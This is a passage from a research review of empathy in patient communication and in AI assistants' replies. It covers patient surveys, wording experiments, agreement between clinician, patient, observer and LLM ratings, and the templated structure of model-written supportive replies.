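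The people in Glasgow also wanted the relationship to be "genuine", though they seem to have meant something different from the students. For the students, genuine empathy mostly meant feeling it. The people in Glasgow judged doctors by whether they engaged with the patient and spoke plainly. They were happy with direct talk from a doctor who respected them, but found it belittling from one who didn't. Neither warmth nor bluntness was enough if the doctor didn't seem interested.

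The complaints Mercer and colleagues describe are mainly about hurry, poor explanations and doctors who didn't listen. This might mean that stock phrases bother patients less than they bother students. But the researchers asked about good and bad experiences in general, and few people would think to mention "I'm sorry to hear that" unless asked.

A much smaller study also suggests that listening matters. Park, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Visualizing Empathy in Patient-Practitioner Interactions Using Eye-Tracking Technology*, interviewed six patients of one practitioner of traditional Korean medicine. One said she had felt no empathy from a doctor who didn't seem to be listening and spoke as if she already knew everything. Yet the patient with the same number in the study's table gave the practitioner 50 out of 50 for empathy on a questionnaire. She may have been describing a different doctor,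 but if not, the questionnaire didn't capture a serious complaint.

The most direct evidence about phrases comes from American emergency departments. *Improving perceptions of empathy in patients undergoing low-yield computerized tomographic imaging* (2018) reports a survey in which researchers asked 305 patients at nine sites which of 11 statements from a doctor would be important to them. All the patients were having a CT scan despite being at low risk, and the researchers hoped better communication might reduce unnecessary scans.

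| What the doctor says they have considered, or explains | Patients who rated it important |
|---|---|
| What the patient said about the reason for coming | 88% |
| Vital signs and physical examination | 86% |
| Past medical history | 84% |
| What earlier research says about the condition | 79% |
| Possible kidney injury from the test | 78% |
| Radiation from the test | 77% |
| The cost of care to the patient | 59% |

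The top statement began "I have carefully considered what you told me". Its lead over the next two is too small to mean much, but all three tell the patient that the doctor has thought about this particular case. The researchers describe the pattern as a preference for cognitive reassurance and medical knowledge. Emergency department patients have good reason to care about both, but someone who had just lost a parent might rank the statements differently.

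A doctor could say the winning phrase to any patient, including one whose story the doctor had barely heard. The survey measured how much patients valued the idea of careful consideration, but gave them no way to check that it had taken place. An assistant that opened every answer with this phrase would miss the point of the survey's result. Mentioning the sister, or explaining how her history affects the advice, would be better evidence that the assistant had considered what the woman wrote.

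### Experiments on wording

In *Can 40 seconds of compassion reduce patient anxiety?*, Fogarty, Curbow and colleagues (1999) tested the effect of compassionate words by randomly assigning 123 breast cancer survivors and 87 women without cancer to watch one of two videos. One showed a doctor in a standard consultation, and the other showed a similar consultation with a short compassionate segment added.

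Both videos made viewers anxious, but the compassionate one did so less. After adjusting for how anxious the women were beforehand, average anxiety was 40 among those who saw the compassionate video and 45 among the others. Viewers also found the compassionate doctor warmer and more caring, and were more inclined to believe the doctor wanted what was best for the patient. The extra segment didn't change which treatment they would choose. Both groups remembered fairly little of the medical information, and *Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression* reports that those who saw the compassionate version remembered slightly less.

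Every woman in that group watched the same recording, so the doctor's words were not tailored to any of them. This is good evidence that a script can reassure people who hear it for the first time. However, the women were watching someone else's consultation, and the extra segment also gave them more time seeing and hearing the doctor.

*Communicating the diagnosis of cancer or depression*, discussed above, adapted existing scripts in which an oncologist tells a patient that she has lymphoma into scripts about depression. Only the symptoms and the diagnosis changed, so "lump" became "stress". The empathic version's advantage in patients' ratings did not differ significantly between the two illnesses, although with 136 participants the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The result still suggests that quite general expressions of empathy can work in more than one setting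 if they come at a suitable moment, such as just after bad news.

A trial with real patients was less encouraging. For *Preconsultation compassion video to reduce anxiety among patients*, Winn, Grana and colleagues (2024) emailed a video to about 2,000 people before their first appointment at a cancer centre. Half received a compassionate video and half a standard introduction. Among the 362 who completed the anxiety questionnaire on arrival, the median score was 7 in both groups.

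Only a quarter of those people said they had watched the video, so it is not surprising that the two groups as a whole did not differ. But even among those who had watched, the 46 who saw the compassionate video were no less anxious than the 45 who saw the standard one, though these groups are small. The video also reached patients before they had told anyone at the centre what was worrying them, and some time before their anxiety was measured, so it may have failed because of its timing, its generality or the delay.

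These experiments compared a consultation or message containing scripted compassion with one containing less of it or none. None of them compared a stock sentence with one written for the specific case.

### The case for stock phrases

Harvey and Stacey also interviewed nine teachers, some of whom agreed that their school's statements could sound robotic but still defended them. One compared the phrases to training wheels, which remind beginners to say something and become unnecessary with practice. Ten of the 23 students, including some of the critics, said that what they had learned had become more natural and had helped them or their classmates to listen or to express empathy they really felt. In the pharmacy study, after a tutor praised one student's empathy, the student made a point of acknowledging what real patients were going through and felt that this helped.

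The phrases can also be taught, which may not be true of compassion. One tutor in the 2021 study by Laughey and colleagues thought students could learn compassionate behaviour but wasn't sure they could learn compassion. The recorded consultations suggest that clinicians often say nothing about a patient's worry, so without a stock phrase they may not acknowledge it at all. Even a slightly stiff "that sounds hard" is probably better than passing over the worry to ask about symptoms.

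Some formulas also require more attention from the speaker than others. The American school taught students to say "you feel (blank), because (blank)". Students disliked it, and one pointed out that he would never tell a friend, "you feel sad, because your dog passed away". But to fill in the blanks, a student has to identify an emotion and a reason. "You feel frightened because your sister's started out as nothing" is clumsy, but a student would have to take in the remark about the sister to say it, and the woman could correct it. A student could say "I'm sorry to hear that" in response to any bad news.

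The comparison with training wheels is imperfect because training wheels are meant to come off, whereas students have a reason to keep using the phrase as long as an examination awards marks for it. The apology for the missing sandwich suggests how far the habit can spread.

### What makes a phrase sound hollow

There is little evidence that patients detect insincerity, although trainees mostly blame it when empathy seems formulaic. A physician associate student told Laughey and colleagues about watching a professional respond to a patient who was in tears over a cat. The professional responded so well that the student thought he understood, until the patient left and the professional laughed. Insincerity clearly troubles the person who has to speak, and it can show in a blank face or a flat voice. In text, a reader has only the words and has to judge sincerity by how well they match what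 the reader wrote.

How often people hear a phrase probably affects how they react to it. This could explain why simulated patients and teachers are so alert to formulas, while women who saw a scripted video once found it reassuring. None of these studies tested how patients react when they hear the same phrase for the tenth time. Someone who talks to an assistant every week could soon hear a phrase that often, which would make them more like a simulated patient than like a patient who sees a doctor twice a year.

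Bad timing can make even a sincere sentence unconvincing. The doctor who says sorry and moves on to the next question gives the patient no reason to believe it, a problem the Norwegian student who worried about sounding "made up" had noticed. The emailed video may also have been badly timed, though it had several other problems.

Lack of fit seems the best explanation for most of the complaints. It accounts for the smoker whom students kept calling frustrated, the solemn apology over a sandwich and the health advice that ignored what people in Glasgow could buy. It also helps explain the other faults, since repetition becomes obvious when the same words follow very different disclosures, and a sentence that ignores what the patient has just said sounds insincere whatever the speaker feels. The video experiments limit this conclusion, because general words helped when the situation plainly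 called for them. "I'm so sorry" fits a bereavement without tailoring, but it does much less for a woman who has hinted that her sister's lump turned out to be cancer.

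## Rating studies: whether clinicians, patients, observers and language models agree

To see whether judgements of empathy agree, researchers compare several ratings of the same conversations or clinicians. Clinicians' ratings of their own empathy are almost unrelated to their patients' ratings. Trained observers' ratings are usually only slightly closer to those of patients. Language models' ratings can match those of trained observers quite closely, but that doesn't mean they capture how a reply felt to the person who received it.

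### What each instrument measures

The Jefferson Scale of Empathy, a widely used questionnaire for clinicians, follows Hojat's mainly cognitive definition. Its developers also wrote a short version that patients use to rate a clinician. A team led by Mercer developed another patient questionnaire, the Consultation and Relational Empathy (CARE) measure. Mercer's definition of clinical empathy also requires clinicians to check their understanding with the patient and act on it.

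| Instrument | Who answers | What they judge | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jefferson Scale | Clinician | Agreement with 20 statements about their own empathy | 20–140 |
| Jefferson patient scale | Real or simulated patient, sometimes an observer | Agreement with 5 statements about the clinician | 5–35 |
| CARE | Patient | 10 aspects of the consultation, from poor to excellent | 10–50 |
| Global rating | Anyone | How empathic the clinician was overall | Often 1–10 |
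| Observer coding | Trained coder | Each emotional remark and the reply to it | A count or a rate |

Scores from these instruments would differ somewhat even if everyone answered honestly, because felt, expressed and perceived empathy can diverge. Patients' scores also cluster near the top of the scale. *Physician Empathy and Chronic Pain Outcomes* reports that about a quarter of patients gave the maximum score when researchers were developing CARE.

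### Clinicians and their patients

*Physicians' self-assessed empathy levels do not correlate with patients' assessments* (Bernardo, Cecílio-Fernandes and colleagues, 2018) compared 51 physicians' ratings of their own empathy with the average ratings from each physician's patients, using 945 patients at two Brazilian clinics. Correlations run from −1 to 1, and 0 means the two sets of scores are unrelated. Physicians' scores on the Jefferson Scale had a correlation of 0.01 with patients' scores on CARE and 0.23 with patients' scores on the patient version of the Jefferson Scale, which was not statistically significant. With only 51 physicians, the true correlations could be as high as about 0.3 and 0.5, so a modest relationship is still possible.

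The part of the Jefferson Scale on taking the patient's perspective did correlate with the patient version, at 0.30. But a later Brazilian study of 86 trainees and 566 patients, *Investigating the relation between self-assessment and patients’ assessments of physicians-in-training empathy*, reports a correlation of 0.01 for the same part and 0.24 for a different part, on compassionate care. These correlations look like chance because they appeared in a different part of the scale in each study.

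The scale's developers got a similar result with 29 American physicians in *Patient perceptions of physician empathy, satisfaction with physician, interpersonal trust, and compliance*. Patients gave an average of 30.1 out of 35 to physicians in the top third for self-reported empathy and 28.8 to those in the bottom third, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Even so, self-reported empathy sometimes predicts patients' health. *The Jefferson Scale of Empathy* treats patient outcomes as the decisive test of an empathy questionnaire, and cites American and Italian studies in which diabetic patients did better when their physicians scored high on the scale. The 29 physicians had completed the scale for a project on diabetes outcomes. But high scorers may differ from other doctors in more than empathy, and the same caveat applies to the diabetes research that O'Reilly cites.

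Clinicians' self-ratings have been less useful for predicting how patients feel. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations* (Hoffstädt, Stouthard and colleagues, 2020), oncologists and 41 women with incurable breast cancer rated the oncologist's empathy in the same consultation from 0 to 100. The correlation between their ratings was only 0.12. The women's ratings averaged 85, while the oncologists' averaged 62.

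Women who perceived more empathy were less anxious and distressed afterwards, and more satisfied. The oncologists' self-ratings predicted none of these outcomes. However, the women reported both the empathy they perceived and how they felt, so a woman who left in a good mood may have rated everything favourably.

Self-reports may also show a trend that observers don't see. Many medical educators believe that students lose empathy during training, mostly based on questionnaires in which students rate themselves. At one American medical school, trained staff watched 129 students in an objective structured clinical examination (OSCE) and scored their empathic behaviour. Students in their second year of clinical placements did no worse than those in their first, and possibly a little better (p = 0.09). The staff saw different students in each year and none from before placements began, so a decline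 is still possible. But self-ratings could also fall because students become more self-critical, with no change in how they treat patients.

*Educational and Professional Development Interventions to Strengthen Empathy, Compassion, and Relational Care*, a systematic review, reports the same pattern as the training trials. Professionals' self-ratings and results on educational tests improved more consistently than patients' experience of empathy did.

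### Observers, simulated patients and real patients

*Measuring empathy in OSCEs* (Hepner, Cerutti and colleagues, 2026) compared measures of empathy for 56 medical students in Geneva. In 2022, each student spent 18 minutes with a simulated patient, who might complain of headaches and fear a ruptured aneurysm. The student, the simulated patient and an experienced teacher who watched the recording each rated the student's empathy from 1 to 10. Coders used VR-CoDES to score how often students in the recordings acknowledged the patient's emotion or expressed empathy, and also rated non-verbal behaviour, such as posture and tone of voice. The table shows the correlations.

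| | Simulated patient's rating | Observer's rating | Coded verbal empathy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student's self-rating | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.22 |
| Simulated patient's rating | – | 0.44 | 0.27 |
| Observer's rating | 0.44 | – | 0.56 |
| Non-verbal behaviour (excluding facial expression) | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.38 |

No correlation with students' self-ratings was statistically significant. Most students gave themselves about 7, which left little variation for other people's ratings to correlate with.

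Hepner and colleagues conclude that ratings by simulated patients and observers are valid measures of empathic behaviour. The observer's ratings correlated with the coding at 0.56 and 0.66, but the observer also worked on the coding, so these correlations partly reflect one person's consistency. The simulated patients' ratings are better evidence because they came from other people, but they correlated less well with the coding. Five women played the patients, and if some rated more strictly than others, this would have weakened the correlations a little.

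Non-verbal behaviour predicted the simulated patients' ratings at least as well as words did. An assistant's user sees only text, so a coder who reads the same text might predict the user's reaction better than coders predict a patient's.

Real patients agree only weakly with observers. Burt, Abel and colleagues (2016), in *Rating Communication in GP Consultations*, filmed family doctors' consultations in England and had four experienced communication teachers rate 56 of them. The correlation between the raters' average and the patient's own rating was 0.29. Patients had scored half of these consultations unusually low, and this wide spread of scores probably made the correlation higher than it would be in ordinary practice.

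Patients and raters mostly agreed about good communication but not about bad. In the third of consultations that raters scored highest, 15 of 18 patients gave at least 75 out of 100, as did 8 of 19 in the lowest third. Burt and colleagues suggest that some patients are reluctant to criticise a doctor. Patients may also consider things a rater can't see, such as years of good care.

Other studies offer more support for observers' ratings. *Physicians’ attention to patients’ communication cues can improve patient satisfaction with care* links what raters saw in recorded visits to patients' perception of empathy, though it included only a small number of patients at one institution.

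In *Which clinician responses to emotion are associated with more ...*, patients tended to rate their care highly when clinicians responded explicitly to an emotion but left less room for further talk about it. Ratings also tended to be high when clinicians gave information or advice, and low when their responses were neutral or passive. This complicates using October's finding about pauses to define a good reply. A pause may lead a family to say more about their fears, but a direct answer may earn a better rating, so a developer has to decide which result matters in a given conversation.

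### Reliability and validity

A measure is reliable if another rater, or the same rater on another day, would produce much the same score. It is valid if the score reflects what the researcher wants to measure. Suppose two coders count the empathic phrases in six visits, and each patient then says how understood they felt, from 0 to 10. These numbers are invented:

| Visit | Coder A | Coder B | Patient felt understood |
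|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 | 9 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| 6 | 5 | 4 | 6 |

The coders match exactly on four visits and differ by one on the other two, giving a correlation of 0.94. But the correlation between either coder's count and the patients' ratings is 0. Both coders counted phrases accurately, but we can't tell from their counts which patients felt understood. The first doctor might have used no stock phrases but asked what happened to the patient's sister, and the last two might have kept saying "that must be hard" while reading the screen.

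The real studies show a milder version of this problem. Coders in the Geneva study agreed closely with each other when identifying emotional remarks (kappa 0.87) and classifying the replies (kappa 0.80), but their scores for verbal empathy correlated at only 0.27 with the simulated patients' ratings.

With Burt's data it is possible to work out how much of the disagreement comes from unreliable raters. The variance in scores between consultations was 1.01, and the variance between raters of the same consultation was 1.18. Averaging four raters divides their disagreement by four:

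$$\text{reliability} = \frac{1.01}{1.01 + 1.18/4} \approx 0.77$$

Ratings from the four raters had a reliability of 0.77, whereas a single rater's would have had 0.46. Correcting for the remaining unreliability raises the correlation with patients only from 0.29 to 0.33 (0.29/√0.77), so even a hundred raters of the same kind would still disagree with patients about much the same consultations.

Averaging patients' ratings might help more. In a simulation by Burt and colleagues, the correlation between doctors' skill and patients' scores rose to 0.97 when each doctor had ratings from 30 patients. But the simulation assumed that patients' scores rise with skill on average and otherwise vary at random. If patients consistently value something that raters ignore, averaging won't remove the difference between their scores.

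### Language models as judges

To test LLM judges, Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*, used 200 written conversations in which one person described a problem and another tried to help. They took 50 from each of four datasets, each with its own questions:

- Empathetic Dialogues has short chats between paid workers. Raters judge empathy, relevance and fluency.
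- EPITOME has replies to posts about mental health on Reddit. Raters look for emotional reactions, interpretations and explorations of the person's feelings.
- Perceived Empathy has written replies to spoken accounts of a difficult situation. Its nine questions include how understood and how validated the person would feel.
- Lend an Ear has longer chats about trouble at work. Raters score the six behaviours that the same research group later used in its coaching experiment.

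Three communication experts, all co-authors of the study, answered all 21 questions. The crowd ratings came from paid workers with little or no training, with one to 11 workers per conversation. Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were given the questions, an explanation of each framework and three examples scored by experts. The models gave similar ratings, so the main analysis uses Gemini's.

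Kumar and colleagues measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The median across the 21 questions was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between Gemini and the experts, and 0.33 between the crowd and the experts. Individual questions varied widely:

| What raters judged | Experts with each other | Gemini with experts | Crowd with experts |
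|---|---|---|---|
| Encouraging elaboration | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.43 |
| Practical advice | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Unsolicited advice | 0.69 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| Validating emotions | 0.39 | 0.63 | 0.32 |
| Paraphrasing to show understanding | 0.43 | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Interpretations (EPITOME) | 0.29 | 0.59 | 0.37 |
| Empathy, as a single question | 0.53 | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Dismissing emotions | 0.49 | 0.17 | 0.12 |

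The experts agreed most about questions and advice, which are easy to identify in a text, and less about whether a reply showed understanding. Gemini did worst at rating whether a reply dismissed emotions, a serious weakness because dismissive replies are among those a developer most needs to catch.

In one conversation, a supporter wrote, "Yea, we all wish things were different". The experts considered this dismissive because it treated one person's trouble as something everyone has. Four crowdworkers each described it differently: as validation, encouragement to elaborate, understanding and dismissal. Crowdworkers gave higher average ratings than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

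Tests with newer models have given broadly similar results. Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026), in *What Users Cannot See*, had Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8-Max rate replies to Reddit users who were venting or asking for advice. The models scored how far each reply soothed the user, reframed the situation or endorsed the user's view of what had happened and who was at fault. Two clinically trained raters also scored 60 of the replies. Their agreement with each other was 0.80 on soothing, 0.69 on reframing and 0.40 on endorsement. Each model's agreement with the raters' average was between 0.63 and 0.72 on all three.

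The two models agreed with each other (0.75 to 0.78) more closely than either agreed with the experts. They may share tendencies that the experts lack, so a developer who checks one LLM judge against another is testing reliability and could miss a mistake common to both.

*HEART* (2026) reports that leading models agreed with human evaluators in about 79% of comparisons between two replies, where guessing would give 50%. In *Modeling of Therapist-Client Dynamics in Psychotherapy Using LLM-Based Assessments* (2026), a model and trained psychology students agreed least about emotional reactions and reflection, which were also the two qualities the students agreed on least among themselves. They agreed most about interpretation, which Kumar's experts had found difficult. Unlike the experts, the students had trained on a shared coding scheme, so interpretation may be easier to judge once raters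 agree on what it means.

### How expert agreement limits the check

If experts can't agree whether a reply showed understanding, a developer has no settled answer to check a model's rating against. Expert agreement therefore limits how well anyone can check a model's ratings, but a model can still agree with the experts' combined rating more than the experts agree with one another. For interpretations, Gemini's agreement with the experts was 0.59, twice the experts' agreement with one another, because Kumar and colleagues compared Gemini with the median of three experts' ratings. Taking the median or the average cancels out some of each expert's quirks.

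A fairer benchmark is how well another expert would do against the same combined rating. If experts correlate with one another at r, an equally good newcomer should correlate with the average of n experts at

$$\frac{r\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{1+(n-1)r}}$$

With three experts and r = 0.58, this gives about 0.68. Gemini's 0.60 is a little lower, but the comparison is rough because it treats kappas as correlations and medians as averages. Northwestern University's press release *Northwestern study finds LLMs are generally reliable for judging empathic communications* (2026) describes the models as almost as good as experts. That seems fair for the typical question but not for dismissal.

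For endorsement, the two experts' ratings correlated at r = 0.40, which gives a benchmark of about 0.48. Both of Chi's models scored above it. But the experts' true agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04 to 0.64, and Chi and colleagues warn against concluding that the models outperformed the experts.

### The recipient's view

These experts were all rating replies written to other people. In the Perceived Empathy dataset, the people who had described their problems also rated how the replies made them feel, on six of the nine questions. On most of these six, the crowd's ratings agreed with theirs more than the experts' did, with a median kappa of 0.33 against 0.11. On the same six questions, Gemini's kappa was 0.45 to 0.63 with the experts but only 0.06 to 0.13 with the crowd, so its ratings probably match the recipients' about as poorly as the experts' do.

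The gap may partly reflect differences in strictness. Kumar and colleagues suggest that recipients and crowdworkers both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings look similar. A consistent difference in strictness also lowers kappa, so experts who ranked the replies in the same order as the recipients but rated them all lower would show poor agreement with them.

Later evidence suggests that strictness isn't the whole explanation. In *SENSE-7* (Suh, Le and colleagues, 2025), 109 office workers rated the empathy of AI replies in their own conversations. A language model's predictions of these ratings had an average correlation of only 0.37 with them, and correlation does not depend on how strict the raters are. The workers' explanations often referred to expectations that did not appear in the conversation. If the woman waiting for her biopsy result can't bear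 to discuss her sister, Reply B's question will upset her, but a judge can't tell that from her message.

A judge can therefore agree closely with observers without having been compared with recipients. In the later coaching experiment by Kumar and colleagues, the model's rankings of conversations correlated at 0.75 to 0.85 with those of 150 people, but these people were choosing between conversations they had not taken part in.

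Recipients' ratings are also incomplete. Untrained raters in Chi's study missed 12 of the 30 instances of endorsement that both experts had found, even though the questionnaire asked about it. These raters were reading replies to strangers, and users may be even less likely to notice when a reply endorses their own opinion. *Invisible Impact of Empathy on Behavioral Change* (2026) used Kumar's judging prompt to score 237 conversations with an exercise-coaching chatbot, and concluded that users struggled to distinguish levels of empathy but still benefited from more of it. Developers therefore need trained raters to check whether a language model judge can spot endorsement or dismissal, and users to check whether it can tell when someone felt understood.

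## Assistants' replies: blinded ratings and text analysis

Raters who don't know who wrote a reply usually find assistants' replies more empathic than those of clinicians and other people. Assistants' replies are also very similar to one another. In a detailed study of their wording, one flexible sequence of supportive moves fit most replies by six language models that were instructed to be empathic, but only 6% of popular human replies on Reddit. But in ordinary conversations about health, models often answer a worry with facts alone, or express sympathy only at the start.

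### Blinded comparisons

*AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals* (Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 15 studies from 2023 and 2024 that compared chatbots with health professionals on questions from real patients. In 13, at least one chatbot got significantly higher empathy ratings. Across the studies that could be pooled, the chatbots' average advantage was 0.87 standard deviations. *AI-Generated Empathy*, a 2026 review by the psychologist Desmond Ong and colleagues, also covers helpers outside medicine, such as crisis-line responders. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) reports that all 19 effect sizes in Ong's analysis favoured AI. The pooled effect was 0.54 standard deviations (Hedges' g).

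If ratings follow a normal distribution, a difference of d standard deviations gives the probability that a randomly chosen AI reply scores higher than a randomly chosen human one:

$$P = \Phi\left(\frac{d}{\sqrt{2}}\right)$$

Here Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. Howcroft's 0.87 gives 73% and Ong's 0.54 gives 65%, so the human reply would still be rated higher 27% to 35% of the time.

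Results varied widely between studies. In Howcroft's review, the AI's advantage was as high as 2.08 standard deviations over staff answering patients' complaints, while dermatologists outscored ChatGPT by 0.99. Differences in who the AI was compared with may partly explain this variation. Only two of the 15 studies used clinicians who were answering their own patients and had access to their records. One was the dermatology study, and in the other ChatGPT's advantage was 0.48, well below the average. The advantage was 1.91 in a 2023 study by Ayers and colleagues, which used physicians' answers to strangers on Reddit. Brief answers from volunteers to strangers are probably easier to outscore.

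The measures were also crude. In most studies, raters answered a single question about empathy. The only study to use a validated questionnaire, the CARE measure, found the smallest advantage for AI (0.15), but it covered only four patient emails.

*Patient perceptions of empathy in physician and artificial intelligence chatbot responses* (Chen, Chauhan and colleagues, 2025) reports ratings by 45 people who had or had once had cancer. Each read ten questions about cancer that other people had posted on Reddit. Every question came with one reply from a physician and three from versions of the chatbot Claude, in random order and without names. One version used a series of three prompts designed to draw out empathy.

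| Writer | Average empathy rating (1–5) | Average length in words |
|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 2.01 | 100 |
| Claude V1 | 3.35 | 192 |
| Claude V2 | 3.72 | 152 |
| Claude V2 with three prompts | 4.11 | 187 |

On the rating scale, 2 meant "poor" and 4 meant "good". Chen and colleagues had planned to recruit 200 people but stopped early because the difference was already large. Three physicians had earlier rated the same replies by physicians and Claude V1. Their ratings were slightly higher than those from people with cancer, but they ranked physicians and Claude in the same order.

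Another patient panel, in *Application of AI Chatbot in Responding to Asynchronous Text-Based Messages*, disagreed. It gave physicians and a chatbot the same median empathy score of 4 for messages about patient education, and the physicians' scores ranged higher.

Length partly explains the AI advantage, but the models' replies must also have something else that raters like. Chen's chatbots wrote far more than the physicians despite instructions to keep to about 100 words, and *Empathy AI in healthcare* reports that longer replies get higher ratings for compassion. In a plastic surgery study that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's full-length replies scored significantly higher than the clinicians', but its brief ones did not. However, Claude V2 outscored Claude V1 with 40 fewer words. In Gueorguieva's first study, Llama 3.1 averaged 147 words and scored 4.14 out of 5 for empathy,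 while human writers with psychology degrees averaged 234 words and scored 3.71.

### The effect of an AI label

Blinded raters judge only the words, but people using an assistant generally know that a machine is replying, and that knowledge lowers ratings. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy*, Rubin, Li and colleagues ran nine studies with 6,282 people, who found AI-written replies more empathic when the label attributed them to a human.

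*What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* separates the effect of who wrote a reply from the effect of who readers thought wrote it. ChatGPT's replies scored higher than physicians', and replies that readers attributed to a physician scored higher than those they attributed to a chatbot. Replies that ChatGPT wrote but the researchers presented as a physician's scored highest.

Most of this research asks onlookers to rate replies, but *AI can help people feel heard* reports the reactions of people who received them. AI messages made recipients feel more heard than human messages did, but this effect was smaller when recipients realised the messages came from AI. The advantage seen in blinded ratings therefore extends to recipients, though it may be weaker for users who know they are talking to an AI.

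It is unclear why the label matters. Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI* suggests that people value empathy partly because it takes the giver's time and attention. APS Observer's *Teaching*, a column on Ong's review, mentions a general mistrust of machines. Either could explain the finding in *AI-Generated Empathy* that people still prefer human empathy, even though they sometimes rate AI higher and even when they would have to wait for a person.

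The label matters more when a developer uses blinded scores to predict how comforted users will be than when the developer is choosing between two replies by the same assistant, since users will see both replies as coming from a machine.

### What one-off ratings leave out

In the usual design, described in APS Observer, people and models respond to a written account of someone's problem, and a separate group rates the responses. Even Chen's participants read answers to other people's questions. Such ratings can't show whether the person who asked felt better, said more or took the advice.

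These ratings also can't show a fault that appears only across many replies, such as a stock opening that loses its effect with repetition. Each of the 500 raters in Gueorguieva's first study read between four and eight replies.

Chatbot users' accounts in interviews are less favorable than the blinded ratings. In *Evaluation of Cancer Survivors’ Experience of Using AI-Based Conversational Tools*, some breast and prostate cancer survivors complained that chatbots lacked empathy, while others didn't want empathy from a chatbot. Newly diagnosed patients in *The Use of Artificial Intelligence Chatbots by Newly Diagnosed Cancer Patients* found chatbots useful for understanding medical terms and preparing for appointments, but no replacement for human empathy. These people knew they were using AI, so the label effect may account for some of the difference. They had also asked their own questions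 and had a personal stake in the answers.

In *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI*, the psychologist Mark Thornton compares a model's reply to the average of many people's guesses, which tends to be more accurate than most of the individual guesses. He suggests that training on vast amounts of human writing similarly averages out the clumsy or self-absorbed things that individuals write, which would explain the high ratings. If he is right, the same averaging would also make the replies similar to one another.

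### Ten tactics

Gueorguieva and colleagues tested how similar replies were by breaking them into tactics, units of supportive language such as validation or advice. Their first study used 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. GPT-4 Turbo, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 each answered every post, and 27 freelance writers with degrees in psychology or a related field wrote 290 replies. Three trained raters developed the categories and marked which phrase served which purpose. They agreed well when they coded the same 100 replies separately (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.78, where 1 is perfect).

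The second, larger study used 1,000 Reddit posts and 2,962 replies from GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen3, which are newer versions of the same models. For the human replies, the researchers took the most upvoted comment of at least 100 words under each post. Claude Sonnet 4.5 labelled the tactics.

The letters below are the ones used in the template. The last three tactics are not part of it.

| Tactic | Letter | Example from the study |
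|---|---|---|
| Emotional expression | X | "I'm so sorry to hear that" |
| Validation | V | "You're not overreacting." |
| Paraphrasing | P | "I'm hearing that you feel overwhelmed" |
| Empowerment | E | "You are going to get through this." |
| Reappraisal | R | "that was out of your control" |
| Information | I | "Flying is the safest form of travel." |
| Advice | A | "Definitely talk to your boss" |
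| Self-disclosure | – | "I've had that happen to me before too" |
| Assistance | – | "Can I do anything to help?" |
| Questioning | – | "How are you feeling?" |

In the first study, people and models both averaged between five and six different tactics per reply, but the models kept using the same ones. Paraphrasing appeared in at least 97% of each model's replies, validation in at least 90% and advice in at least 89%.

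The models' replies rarely included questions. They appeared in 6% of GPT-4 Turbo's replies, 11% of Llama 3.1's and about 1% of Qwen 2.5's, or roughly 18 of the 303 replies altogether. Gueorguieva and colleagues list questions among the tactics that people use and models almost never do. The single-reply format doesn't explain this difference, because the human writers couldn't expect an answer either. Without asking, a supporter has to guess what the trouble is. October's doctors also rarely asked questions.

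### The template

The order of the tactics was also predictable. Gueorguieva and colleagues described it with a regular expression, a notation that programmers use to search for patterns in text. Each reply becomes a string of letters, with consecutive uses of the same tactic counted once. The full template is:

`^X?[PV]+[XE]?[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+[VXER]+[AIP]+`

The symbol `^` marks the start of the reply. Square brackets match any one letter from the set, `?` makes the item before it optional, and `+` means the item before it appears one or more times. For example, `[PV]+` matches P, V, PV and VPV. A matching reply may open with an expression of emotion, then must paraphrase or validate. It may add another emotional expression or some encouragement before moving to advice, information or more paraphrasing. It then alternates between comforting and practical stretches. A shorter reply also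 matches if it stops after any complete stretch from the first `[AIP]+` onwards.

Reply A, from the earlier example of the woman waiting for a biopsy result, makes a short test:

| Words | Tactic | Letter |
|---|---|---|
| "I'm so sorry" | Emotional expression | X |
| "you're going through this." | Paraphrasing | P |
| "Waiting for results is incredibly hard, and whatever you're feeling is completely valid." | Validation | V |
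| "Clinics differ," | Information | I |
| "so ring yours tomorrow and ask when they expect to call." | Advice | A |

The string is XPVIA. `X?` matches the X, `[PV]+` matches PV, `[XE]?` matches nothing and `[AIP]+` matches IA, so the template matches the whole reply. Reply B, which puts the practical answer first, would be IAP followed by a question. It fails at the first letter because only a single emotional expression can come before the required paraphrasing or validation.

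Gueorguieva and colleagues measured how many replies matched and how much of each matching reply the template covered:

| Writer | Replies that matched | Average share of a matching reply covered |
|---|---|---|
| **First study** | | |
| Writers with psychology degrees | 40% | 82% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 83% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 | 85% | 90% |
| Qwen 2.5 | 90% | 92% |
| **Second study** | | |
| Reddit users | 6% | 90% |
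| GPT-4o | 69% | 88% |
| Llama 3.3 | 83% | 91% |
| Qwen3 | 60% | 81% |

The researchers had built the template from the first study's replies, so the second study is the fairer test. Match rates were lower in that study but still far above the human rate.

A reply can match the template without giving any advice, because paraphrasing counts as part of both the comforting opening and the practical part. In the second study, 83% of Llama 3.3's replies matched, although only 55% contained advice and 20% contained information. At most 75% could have contained either, so at least 8% of its replies matched with neither.

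Two replies can also match without sharing any words. Gueorguieva and colleagues point out that, unlike an automated voicemail message, the models often refer to what the user wrote. The template records that a reply paraphrased something, but not whether it mentioned the sister or only "this".

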